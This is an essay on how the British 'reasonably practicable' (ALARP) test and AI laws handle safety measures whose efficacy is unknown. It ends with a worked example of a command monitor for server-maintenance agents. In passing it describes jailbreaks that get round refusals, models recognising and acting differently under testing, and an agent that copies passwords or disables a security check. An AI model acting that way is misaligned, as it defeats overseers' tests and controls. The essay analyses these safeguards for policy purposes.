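# Judging what is "reasonably practicable" when the effect of AI safety measures is unknown

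## The legal test and the figure it needs

"Reasonably practicable" is a legal standard for how much a person or organisation must do to keep others safe, and it is central to British health and safety law. Under its usual reading, which comes from a dispute about a coal mine, whoever has the duty (the duty-holder) must take a safety measure unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk. The comparison is often easy for a guard rail or a pit prop, because everyone knows roughly what it does. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use safety measures, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much harm many of these prevent, so it is unclear what to weigh against the cost.

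### Edwards and the two scales

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to what surrounds it. This one was a fossilised tree. Glassy slants had turned up in that road before, though rarely, and the trial judge found that no inspection would have revealed this one. Edwards's widow sued the National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

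The Board argued that nothing marked this stretch of road as dangerous. If it had to timber this stretch against a defect nobody could see, it would have to timber every road in every mine, including the perfectly safe ones, which would be an impossible burden. The trial judge agreed. He accepted that timbering would have made the road more secure, but found that there was no special reason to timber this road and that timbering all of them was not reasonably practicable.

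In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the trial judge, though its three judges differed on how much of the mine to consider. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where the fall happened. It was four hundred yards long, about half of it was already supported, and he saw no reason why the rest could not have been. Lord Justice Tucker also started from that road, but he would have considered evidence of a plan to secure all the roads in order of priority. Lord Justice Asquith was willing to consider the mines as a whole. The Board had not brought enough evidence to succeed on any of these approaches. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case summary by the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr, the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this roadway was reasonably practicable. Their failure to make that calculation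 was enough for the Board to lose the case.

Lawyers still quote Asquith's account of the computation. He based it on a 1938 judgment by Lord Atkin about mine machinery left unguarded for a few minutes during a repair. Asquith said the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that the measures for averting the risk would involve. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must make this computation before the accident, using what could be known then.

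Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the gross disproportion test in Asquith's famous passage did not decide the case, because he had too little evidence to assess either the risk or the sacrifice needed to avert it. Regulators treat the passage as the definition of "reasonably practicable", even though later judges have questioned the word "gross".

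### SFAIRP, ALARP and who has to prove what

Edwards was a civil claim for compensation, but the modern duty is mostly criminal. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect their employees (section 2) and others whom their work may affect (section 3). As the trade magazine SHP (2023) notes, both duties are qualified by the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Engineers and inspectors more often say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, says in *ALARP "at a glance"* that the two terms mean essentially the same thing, though formal legal documents must use the correct one. The Act defines neither term. A textbook chapter, *Reasonably practicable*, observes that the older civil cases still shape how people read the phrase, even though the Act's general duties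 give nobody a right to sue.

The Act does settle who bears the burden of proof. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), when someone is prosecuted for failing to meet a duty of this kind, the accused has to prove that taking further precautions would not have been reasonably practicable. This reverses the usual position in criminal law. In an exchange recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975), a member of Parliament asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what means were practicable because doing so was part of their duty.

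Walker's reason assumes that the duty-holder is the one with the knowledge. That is fair for a factory owner and a machine guard, but it fits less well when the duty-holder has thought hard about a measure and still cannot say what it would achieve. If such a company left the measure out, it would have to prove that adopting it was not reasonably practicable. It is unclear whether "we could not tell whether it worked" would prove that.

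In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at Britain's nuclear sites, tells its inspectors to disregard whether a duty-holder can afford a measure. Every duty-holder faces the same standard, whatever its size.

### Against the risk, or against the reduction in risk

Asquith weighed the sacrifice against the *risk*. ONR's wording of the usual test weighs it against "the risk reduction that could be achieved". The change looks like a minor rewording, and neither ONR nor HSE presents it as a change in the law. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis use both wordings on a single page. They describe gross disproportion as a comparison between a measure's costs and its "risk reduction benefits", and a few lines later attribute to the courts a comparison between the costs and "the risk".

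For a pit prop, the two wordings give the same result. Asquith spoke of the measures "necessary for averting the risk", and Tucker of measures necessary to eliminate it. If a measure eliminates the risk, the reduction in risk equals the risk, so it does not matter which is weighed. HSE's own extreme examples also assume that the measure works. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. The examples do not cover spending £1 million on a measure that might prevent the explosion.

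The wordings can give different answers when a measure is only partly effective. Suppose a developer could spend £1 million a year on a filter against a kind of misuse that causes, on average, £2 million of harm a year. The sacrifice is smaller than the risk, so the developer must install the filter if those are the two things compared. If the sacrifice is compared with the reduction in risk instead, the answer depends on how much harm the filter prevents. A filter that prevents half the harm saves £1 million a year, which equals its cost, and the developer must still install it. If it prevents only a thousandth of the harm, it saves £2,000 a year, and the cost is five hundred times the benefit.

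Taken literally, then, Asquith's wording would oblige people to buy useless equipment if the danger were large enough. It is hard to believe he meant this, since his phrase about averting the risk presupposes that the measure does avert it. But his test leaves that presupposition implicit, so a court can take it for granted or check it only roughly. Only ONR's wording makes it plain that the comparison depends on how much of the risk the measure removes.

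### The test as a formula

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views in the files of the pipeline operators' association, gives the test as a ratio. If costs divided by benefits exceed a "disproportion factor", the measure is not worth doing for the risk reduction it achieves. Writing out what the benefit consists of gives a version that shows where the trouble lies. The duty-holder must take a measure if

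C ≤ k × p × L × e

- C is the sacrifice, as a cost per year. It covers the duty-holder's own costs, including lost profit, less anything the measure saves.
- k is the disproportion factor: how many times larger than the benefit a cost may be before it counts as grossly disproportionate. It is 1 in ordinary cost-benefit analysis and higher here.
- p is the chance of the harm in a year, before the duty-holder adds the measure.
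- L is the loss if the harm happens, in money. Regulators do put a price on deaths and injuries for this purpose.
- e is the efficacy of the measure, the share of the risk that it removes in real use. It runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the risk is gone), and falls below 0 if the measure makes matters worse.

Together p and L make up Asquith's quantum of risk. He had no e.

In *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, Rushton (2006), an HSE specialist inspector, worked through an example for pipeline operators. A plant will run for 20 years, and each year it has a one in ten thousand chance of an accident that would kill two people. Eliminating the hazard would therefore save an expected 0.004 lives. At the £1.3 million Rushton used for each death, this is worth about £5,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator should be ready to spend up to about £50,000 over the life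 of the plant, or £2,500 a year.

This calculation leaves out e. For assessing the risk reduction, Rushton advises on the slide that the "simplest is to assume elimination", which means setting e = 1. If the measure removed only a tenth of the risk, the £2,500 a year would fall to £250.

If a measure costs too much even on the assumption that it removes the whole risk, the duty-holder can reject it without learning anything about e. But if the measure passes this test, the duty-holder has learned very little, because it might still cost too much if e is really 0.02.

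HSE writes that there is no simple formula for computing what is ALARP. ONR calls the test primarily qualitative and reduces it to two questions: what more could the duty-holder do, and why should it not do it? Cost-benefit analysis can support an answer but is not enough on its own, and most ALARP demonstrations do not use it. So a missing figure for e does not by itself stop anyone from applying the test. But a qualitative argument still has to include some view of whether the measure has any effect, and "the reduction in risk is marginal" is a claim about e even without a number. AI is also highly novel, and Rushton told the pipeline operators that novel situations usually do need quantification, although a demonstration need not be quantitative.

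Of the five terms, C is the easiest to estimate for AI, because a developer can count computing time, salaries and weeks of delay. The loss from a safeguard that also turns away harmless requests is harder to estimate. Only the duty-holder's own sacrifice counts, so users' annoyance seems to matter only as far as it loses the company business. Regulators and courts choose k, so it can't be measured. Estimates of p and L are poor, particularly for the gravest harms, which have no accident record. HSE has dealt with this difficulty for decades. Its guidance accepts that duty-holders are likely to have limited information about how often accidents happen and how many people they might kill, and tells them to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer holds. HSE's examples of what people tend not to know leave out efficacy, which should come first in any such list for AI.

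The figure e is the share of the risk that a measure removes, not the share of attempts or incidents it stops. A filter might stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests and still have an e well below 0.99, if the one that gets through comes from the most capable and determined person. A measure's e also depends on the measures already in place, because the duty always concerns the next measure and the share of the remaining risk that it removes. A second filter that catches the same requests as the first adds nothing, even if it would work well alone. In practice, e can also be negative, because a measure can add more risk than it removes. ONR expects duty-holders to consider whether a safety measure could bring new risks, for instance by going off when it should not. In AI, the equivalent might be an automatic check that reassures staff so much that they stop looking for themselves.

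### What the AI measures do

A mitigation is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A few come up often.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The developer starts with a language model that can already write fluently, has it produce several answers to the same request, and asks people which they prefer. From many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score r, usually so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on r(A) − r(B). The language model is then trained further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. People can reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but the process directly rewards answers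 that look good to a rater. RLHF is also part of what makes the product usable at all, so it is unclear what "the same system without the measure" would be, and estimating e requires a comparison with that system.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers collect or generate such requests, for example for help with making a weapon, and train the model on suitable refusals. They usually mix in harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, so that the model does not learn to refuse because of a single word. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, along with everything else it has learned. This training makes the model less likely to answer but does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind the answer. People can still look for a phrasing that gets round the refusal,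 commonly called a jailbreak.

Input and output filters are separate from the main model. An input filter, typically a smaller model trained to classify text, checks a request before the main model receives it. An output filter checks the answer, sometimes while the main model is still writing it, and can cut it off. Each filter scores the text and blocks it if the score is above a threshold the developer sets. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. A developer can replace a filter in an afternoon without retraining the main model, but anyone who has a copy of the main model can run it without filters.

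Monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs, actions or written reasoning for signs of harm. It overlaps with filtering but usually covers a longer period. A monitor may follow an AI agent through hours of work on a computer, or compare one customer's requests over several weeks, to find patterns that no single message would reveal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and checking it helps to the extent that it reflects what actually drives their behaviour. The monitor, often itself an AI model, passes suspicious cases to a person or halts the action until someone has looked. If nobody responds to its alarms, its efficacy is zero, so the e of monitoring depends on staffing and procedure at least as much as on software.

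### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows how well it works" can describe quite different situations, and the law has reason to treat them differently.

Sometimes e is unknown because nobody has compared the harm that occurs with a measure in place to the harm that occurs without it. This is true of many AI mitigations. There may be a good reason. A developer is unlikely to release an unprotected copy of its model to count the victims, and if the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, there is nothing to count with or without the measure. But it may also be that nobody tried. In that case the duty-holder is much like the Coal Board, whose officials had never considered the question. Because section 40 places the burden of proof on the accused, not knowing e is a poor defence if a modest study would have provided it.

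Sometimes the only available figures come from tests. A developer may know that its model refused 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests, or that hired attackers needed forty hours to get past a filter. Neither number is e. The requests may not resemble what real attackers send, and the hired attackers may be less skilled, less patient or fewer than real ones. Testing AI also raises a problem that testing pit props does not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. Even a careful test may then show only how the model behaves in tests. The duty-holder has some evidence but has to discount it, and the test does not show by how much.

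Sometimes a figure that was right when measured has since gone out of date. Developers update their models, and a safeguard that suited one version may suit the next less well. Once one attacker finds a phrasing that works, others can copy it the same day, so e may drop even if the developer changes nothing. Timber props in a mine also rot, but nothing is searching for ways past them. Asquith wanted the computation done before the accident, and for a mine road one computation might serve for years. ONR treats the duty as a continuing one, which duty-holders must revisit as circumstances change. For a mitigation whose efficacy may not outlast the next model release, that means measuring again as attacks change, and the cost of doing so presumably belongs in C.

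## Where AI law and company policy use such a test

The full test of weighing cost against risk applies to AI mainly through workplace safety law, which covers nearly everything people use at work. Laws written specifically for AI use looser versions of this test, with words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "technically feasible". How much it matters that a measure's effect is unknown depends on whether the law takes cost into account, whether the measure must be shown to work, and who has to show it.

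### Workplace safety law

Britain has no dedicated frontier AI statute, and an employer that uses AI has the same duties under the 1974 Act as any other. If software sets the pace of work in a warehouse and people get hurt, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Section 6 of the Act adds duties for companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work. They must arrange whatever testing "may be necessary" to make the equipment safe, so a supplier who never found out whether a safeguard worked could be in breach for that reason alone. But Parliament wrote the section with machinery in mind, and it is doubtful whether software sold on its own counts as equipment. Section 3, which protects the public, has no exception for companies that train AI models, though a prosecution over a chatbot's answers would be a new use of it.

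Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted in some form, defines "reasonably practicable", as the British Act does not. Section 18 makes it what is "reasonably able to be done", after weighing all relevant matters. The section lists five:

- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
- how much harm might result
- what the duty-holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and about ways of dealing with it
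- the "availability and suitability" of those ways
- their cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk"

Efficacy fits most naturally under "suitability", since a control that does nothing is not suitable. The section does not indicate how effective a control must be, or how sure anyone must be that it works. The duty-holder may consider cost only after assessing the risk and the available controls. The drafters also kept Asquith's comparison of cost with the whole *risk*, so "suitability" is the main ground for ruling out useless measures.

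The third item matters for AI because it covers what a duty-holder *ought* to know about controls, so a company cannot improve its position by declining to read the research on its own safeguards. In Australia, though, the prosecution must prove that a further measure was reasonably practicable. If nobody can tell whether a monitoring system would have prevented an injury, that doubt helps the defendant in Australia but the prosecution in Britain.

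### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most of the detailed duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education and employment. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Under the text consolidated to July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and, where appropriate, add "adequate mitigation and control measures" for risks it cannot eliminate. The 
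remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, was stricter. It called for reducing risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that this was unworkable, because a developer can always add another measure and the draft gave no principled basis for deciding when to stop.

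Their main evidence comes from medical devices, where European law already used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP. The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce every risk regardless of economic considerations. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. One trade article advised companies that wanted to track economic considerations to use a separate document. Some of these complaints came from people who would have preferred a looser rule, and they don't show that devices became less safe. They do suggest that companies kept weighing costs, but less openly.

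In practice, the stopping point was the "state of the art", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought meant something close to good industry practice. They expected AI companies to follow the large technology firms, which can change how much risk they accept for commercial reasons. They gave the example of Google, which was trying to keep up with OpenAI when it announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept.

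They preferred a standard of reasonableness, based on negligence law. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care considers how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what the precaution would cost, and how much it would hinder a useful activity. For example, nobody adopts a speed limit of 5 km per hour, although it would prevent many deaths. They acknowledged a serious objection, that AI companies would make these value judgments themselves and have an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. In response, they proposed weighting the test towards safety, resolving uncertainty in favour of precaution, and giving regulators and affected groups a say. They suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the competing drafts, partly because its gross disproportion test is already weighted towards safety.

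I think they were right about the stopping point, but their proposal does not supply the missing figure.

Resolving uncertainty in favour of precaution makes sense when the danger is uncertain, but it is less clear how this principle applies to a safeguard that may do nothing.

The final text took "technically feasible" from the European Parliament's draft. It took a limit on the whole article from the draft of the Council, which represents the member states, so the article covers only risks "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information. The Parliament had also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with outside experts and stakeholders involved where relevant. The final text dropped both of these requirements, along with ALARP. Article 9 therefore does not explicitly mention cost, though "reasonably" leaves room to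 argue about whether it counts.

Under the Council's limit, if no known measure works against a risk, a provider could argue that the risk cannot be "reasonably mitigated" and so falls outside Article 9 altogether. If that argument succeeded, not knowing which measures work would reduce the provider's duty. A regulator would presumably reply that the provider could still redesign the system or narrow its intended use.

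Providers must test high-risk systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have set in advance, and their technical documentation must demonstrate compliance. The provider must therefore show that the system passes, but passing does not establish how much each safeguard contributes.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 9.

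### A ban that depends on safeguards

The same amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added a ban that comes closer to the problem of unknown efficacy than anything in Article 9. Providers may not market an AI system intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also may not market a general image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to "reliably prevent" it. The law set the ban to start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

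The law's preamble lists measures that could count, including refusal training, output controls and content filtering. It treats measures as adequate if they both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking into account foreseeable attempts to bypass them. A provider that only installed the same filter as everyone else would meet only the first condition. The preamble helps to interpret the ban but is not a rule, and it does not define "sufficiently". Since measures need only be "reasonable for the specific AI system", providers can probably take cost into account.

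This case is easier than most because investigators can prompt an image generator for prohibited material a thousand times and count how often it produces any, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of an attack with a biological weapon.

### The most capable models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Its main duty, as worded on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The clause does not mention reasonableness, feasibility or cost, or set how much mitigation is enough. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and ComplexDiscovery (2026) reported that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, would take on its full enforcement role a year later.

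The detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter was written by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company can use the code to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not "conclusive evidence". In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

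A company that signs the Code may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are "acceptable". Each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, usually as tiers of model capability, and must add a safety margin that allows for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and "appropriate", which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose".

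The Code works differently from ALARP. If a model's risk is above the company's acceptable level and the only remedy is extremely expensive, ALARP might let the company forgo the remedy by showing gross disproportion, but the Code requires it to pay for the remedy or hold the model back. If the risk is already acceptable and a cheap filter would halve it, ALARP would require the filter. The Code probably would not, unless the filter had become part of the state of the art, which the Code's preamble expects signatories often to adopt.

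Under ALARP, uncertainty about efficacy makes it unclear whether the company must add the next measure, whereas under the Code it should widen the safety margin, which makes release harder to justify. The Code therefore places the burden of uncertainty on the developer, at least formally, but the developer also decides how wide the margin is.

The Code requires more evidence about mitigations than the other rules here. Signatories must test mitigations in proportion to how heavily the decision to release relies on them. They must consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Their report to the AI Office must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. That is close to the comparison needed to estimate e. But the Code allows purely qualitative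 risk estimates, so a company may report that its safeguards bring a risk down from "critical" to "moderate" without quantifying the difference.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate, and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The law does not impose a general duty to reduce risk to any particular level, so a company could comply by describing a weak approach and following it. The state's attorney general enforces the law and would have to prove a breach.

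SB 53 does use a reasonableness test in its rule against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". So a developer may be liable for overstating how well its safeguards work, even though the law never required them to work that well. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required reasonable care to prevent serious harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

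New York came closer to a substantive test. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties modelled largely on SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

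| Law | Does cost count? | Must the measure be shown to work? | Who must show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: 1974 Act | Yes, if grossly disproportionate | No explicit rule, but equipment suppliers must test | The accused |
| Australia: section 18 | Yes, after risk and controls | It must be "suitable" | The prosecution |
| EU: Article 9 | Not mentioned; "reasonably" leaves room | The system must pass tests | The provider |
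| EU: ban on sexual images | Probably, through "reasonable" | Yes, "demonstrably", under the preamble | Not stated |
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Not as a reason to accept a higher risk | Yes, in proportion to reliance on it | The developer |
| California: SB 53 | Left to the developer | No set standard | The developer describes its approach; the state proves a breach |
| New York: RAISE Act | Left to the developer | No set standard | As in California |

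### Company policies

SB 53 and the Code both leave much to the frameworks that companies write for themselves, so a test weighing cost against risk could appear there. The 2025 versions of the three best-known frameworks contained no such test, and none committed the company to keep adding measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to measures that would keep risks below "acceptable levels", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relied on judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable. All three tied stronger safeguards to thresholds of model capability.

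Commercial cost could still influence OpenAI's requirements, because the company reserved the right to adjust them if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This concession to competition does not require anyone to compare the cost of a particular safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid promising such a comparison, because SB 53 would require a large developer to carry it out if its framework included one.

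## The view that judgement and precaution can fill the gap

Anyone applying the full legal test to an AI safeguard would find no figure for its efficacy. British safety regulators, and the engineers who write safety arguments for them, reply that they have rarely had such a figure either. They deal with reactors, chemical works and rockets, where the worst accidents are too rare to yield useful statistics, and they decide what is reasonably practicable mainly by argument. On their view, a developer that can't say how much harm a monitoring system prevents can still explain what the system is meant to stop, what else might stop it, and why the company should be allowed to operate without the system.

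### Why the second question does most of the work

ONR asks what more the duty-holder could do and why it should not do it. Under the second question, the duty-holder must explain why leaving a measure out is acceptable, but doesn't have to show that a measure works before adopting it. ONR expects the explanation to consist of "objective, balanced and properly-reasoned arguments" supported by evidence. Not knowing whether a measure works is a poor reason to leave it out, since it is equally a reason to think that the measure might work.

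ONR also doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument, or as an excuse for poor engineering or an intolerable risk. Nor should a duty-holder use one to reject relevant good practice (the controls that a regulator normally accepts as enough) unless its alternative is demonstrably as good or better. So if a company guessed an efficacy of 0.01 for a monitoring system and calculated that the system was not worth buying, an ONR inspector would not accept this calculation alone and would want to know why the company thought the monitor would do so little.

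For familiar risks, good practice usually determines what is reasonably practicable without anyone having to assess efficacy. ONR accepts that good practice helps less in new circumstances, and then treats it as a starting point for a fuller argument from first principles. That argument consists largely of comparing options.

### Starting from the safest option

ONR calls this comparison "optioneering". The duty-holder lists every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations, explains how it compared them, and picks the safest one that is reasonably practicable. Inspectors look for a comparison that starts with the safest option.

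The starting point matters a great deal when a measure's effect is unknown. If a company starts from the cheapest option and works up, it has to justify each extra measure by showing what it adds, which is hard to do without knowing the measure's effect. If it starts from the safest option and works down, it has to justify each thing it gives up, and the same lack of evidence makes it harder to defend saving the money.

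A company that can't reasonably adopt a measure in full must consider adopting part of it. ONR also points out that a simple, quick measure can sometimes bring an early benefit while the company prepares a more complete measure.

Safety engineers can use the hierarchy of controls to rank options roughly before they have any test data. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, and ONR's example is replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that doesn't burn. The next best is to reduce the hazard, for instance by keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site, and the last is to control it. Among controls, ONR prefers robust engineered protection to rules and procedures, and measures that protect everyone to measures that protect one person at a time.

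The hierarchy is the best part of the regulators' case because it steers the duty-holder towards measures whose effect anyone can work out without a trial, though it doesn't supply the missing figure for other measures. An AI agent with no network connection can't send the company's files over the network, so the efficacy of removing the connection is close to 1 for that route. But the efficacy of a monitor that watches a connected agent could be almost anything.

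HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) adds that the existence of measures to control an activity's risks does not by itself entitle anyone to pursue the activity. HSE illustrates the preference for safe design with the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. In that reactor, cooling water that turns to steam can speed up the nuclear reaction, which makes more steam. HSE's nuclear inspectors would not have licensed this design in Britain.

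### What HSE does when the odds are unknown

HSE wrote *Reducing risks, protecting people* to explain its own decisions, not to instruct duty-holders. It did welcome companies that wanted to copy the approach and allowed for the difference in their position. Its separate ALARP guidelines for inspectors, also from 2001, are under review. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework from the 2001 document onto web pages and had "no intent to change the principles".

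Under those principles, HSE first separates uncertainty from ignorance. Ignorance means nobody has thought of something that matters, and the remedy is to bring in people from other disciplines and expose the reasoning to criticism early. Uncertainty means people know what could go wrong but not how likely it is or how bad it would be. Varying the assumptions can help when data are limited. If the model of the accident may be wrong, HSE relies on peer review and rival hypotheses. When nobody can test those hypotheses, it falls back on expert judgement, and then the experts' biases and how they were chosen matter.

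HSE then asks whether the case calls for precaution, and sets two conditions. First, there must be good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. That reason can be a known danger of a similar kind or a sound theory of how the harm would come about. Second, the uncertainty must be too large for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes confidently enough to continue with an ordinary risk assessment. A lack of accidents so far does not settle the question, because HSE does not treat missing evidence of a risk as proof that there is none. It does allow that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be some evidence that the risk is absent.

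If both conditions hold, HSE builds a credible scenario and proceeds as though it were true. When it suspects that a chemical causes cancer, it assumes that exposure will cause cancer, and strict controls follow. The scenario may be the most likely bad case or the worst possible one, depending on how much is unknown. When the likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and looks only at the consequences. When the consequences are very uncertain, it assigns some to the hazard.

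HSE then chooses measures, with a bias towards safety. The bias grows with the uncertainty and the stakes, for example if the harm would be irreversible or fall on future generations. If the benefits of an activity can't justify its risks, HSE considers a ban. It later checks whether the measures did what it intended.

HSE's instructions to inspectors of major-hazard sites come close to making this a rule. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (HID is the HSE division responsible for those sites) tells inspectors to expect duty-holders to adopt any "prima-facie reasonable" measure when uncertainty is large or the worst case could kill many people. Inspectors may also invoke precaution when the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out with confidence. On a natural reading, that covers a measure of unknown efficacy. HSE advises against waiting because people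 can use the need for more information as an excuse to put off deciding, which it calls "paralysis by analysis".

### Rockets with little flight history

A new rocket is a fair comparison for a new AI model because it may have flown only a few times, if at all. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, anyone who wants to launch from Britain must take all reasonable steps to make the risks to other people ALARP, and must persuade the spaceflight regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), that the remaining risk is acceptable.

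The CAA's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* (2021) borrows heavily from HSE, including the test of gross disproportion. The CAA doesn't expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis and has no formula for how far costs may exceed benefits. It gives safety more weight as the risk rises. It says this "compensates to some extent for imprecision" in comparing costs with benefits, because mistakes kill more people when the risk is high. It also warns its staff about applicants who price a "deluxe" version of a safety measure and then reject the measure as too expensive.

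Applicants can estimate how likely an accident is from the record of similar vehicles and the reliability of individual components. CAA (2024) cautions that any such estimate contains a "significant amount of uncertainty", and gives an example in which poisonous gas escapes on the launch pad. The imaginary applicant trusts its controls, so it rates the likelihood as low and justifies this briefly, without a number. It then considers an explosion during fuelling. It has several controls against that too, but it asks what would happen if they failed and finds that gas could reach the neighbouring population. It therefore rates the risk as very high and must look for further measures.

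The spaceflight rules are partly quantitative, however. For the flight itself, the applicant must give a single numerical estimate of the risk of death or serious injury from all the major hazards together. It must also set performance standards, which CAA describes as a way to be confident that controls are working and will remain effective. CAA's *Spaceflight Regulatory Objectives* (2026) also allows for an applicant to fail the safety assessment because it "has not provided sufficient evidence to form a conclusion", so a company that doesn't know whether its safeguards work may not get a licence.

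AI developers differ from rocket companies in two ways. Britain doesn't license AI models, so no regulator can hold one back until there is evidence. A rocket company can also run a valve on a test stand thousands of times, while evaluation awareness and inventive attackers complicate tests of AI. The company's estimates may be rough, but they are based on parts whose behaviour engineers understand.

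### A monitor of unknown value

Suppose a developer wants AI agents to maintain its servers. The company worries that an agent might copy passwords or switch off a security check, because an outsider has tricked it or because something went wrong in its training. The company is considering a monitor, a second model that reads each command before it runs and holds suspicious ones for an engineer to review. The monitor would cost £1 million a year. Nobody knows what share of harmful commands it would catch.

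The company has never had such an incident, but it can infer little from that about the chance of one. Following HSE, it assumes that an agent will try something harmful sooner or later, and finds that the agent could reach customer data and the weights of the company's best model.

The company then lists its options, starting with the safest. It could keep agents off these servers, or let them suggest changes for engineers to carry out. It could let them act but remove the passwords they don't need, or require approval for anything irreversible. It could also let them act freely, with or without the monitor. Suppose the company can show that doing without agents would be a very large sacrifice, and that having engineers type out every change would be nearly as bad. It can't say the same about removing the unneeded passwords, which would take two engineers a fortnight. Removing them therefore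 comes first, and its effect doesn't depend on whether the monitor works.

Some risk remains, because the agents still need to change things on live servers. The company could also add the monitor, which could plausibly work because it reads each command before it takes effect and can stop it. The monitor's cost of a million pounds is small compared with the loss of the weights, so the measure is prima facie reasonable and the company should adopt it. If reading every command would slow the agents too much, the monitor could read only those that touch passwords or send data out of the building. The company could start blocking a simple list of forbidden commands this week while engineers build the rest.

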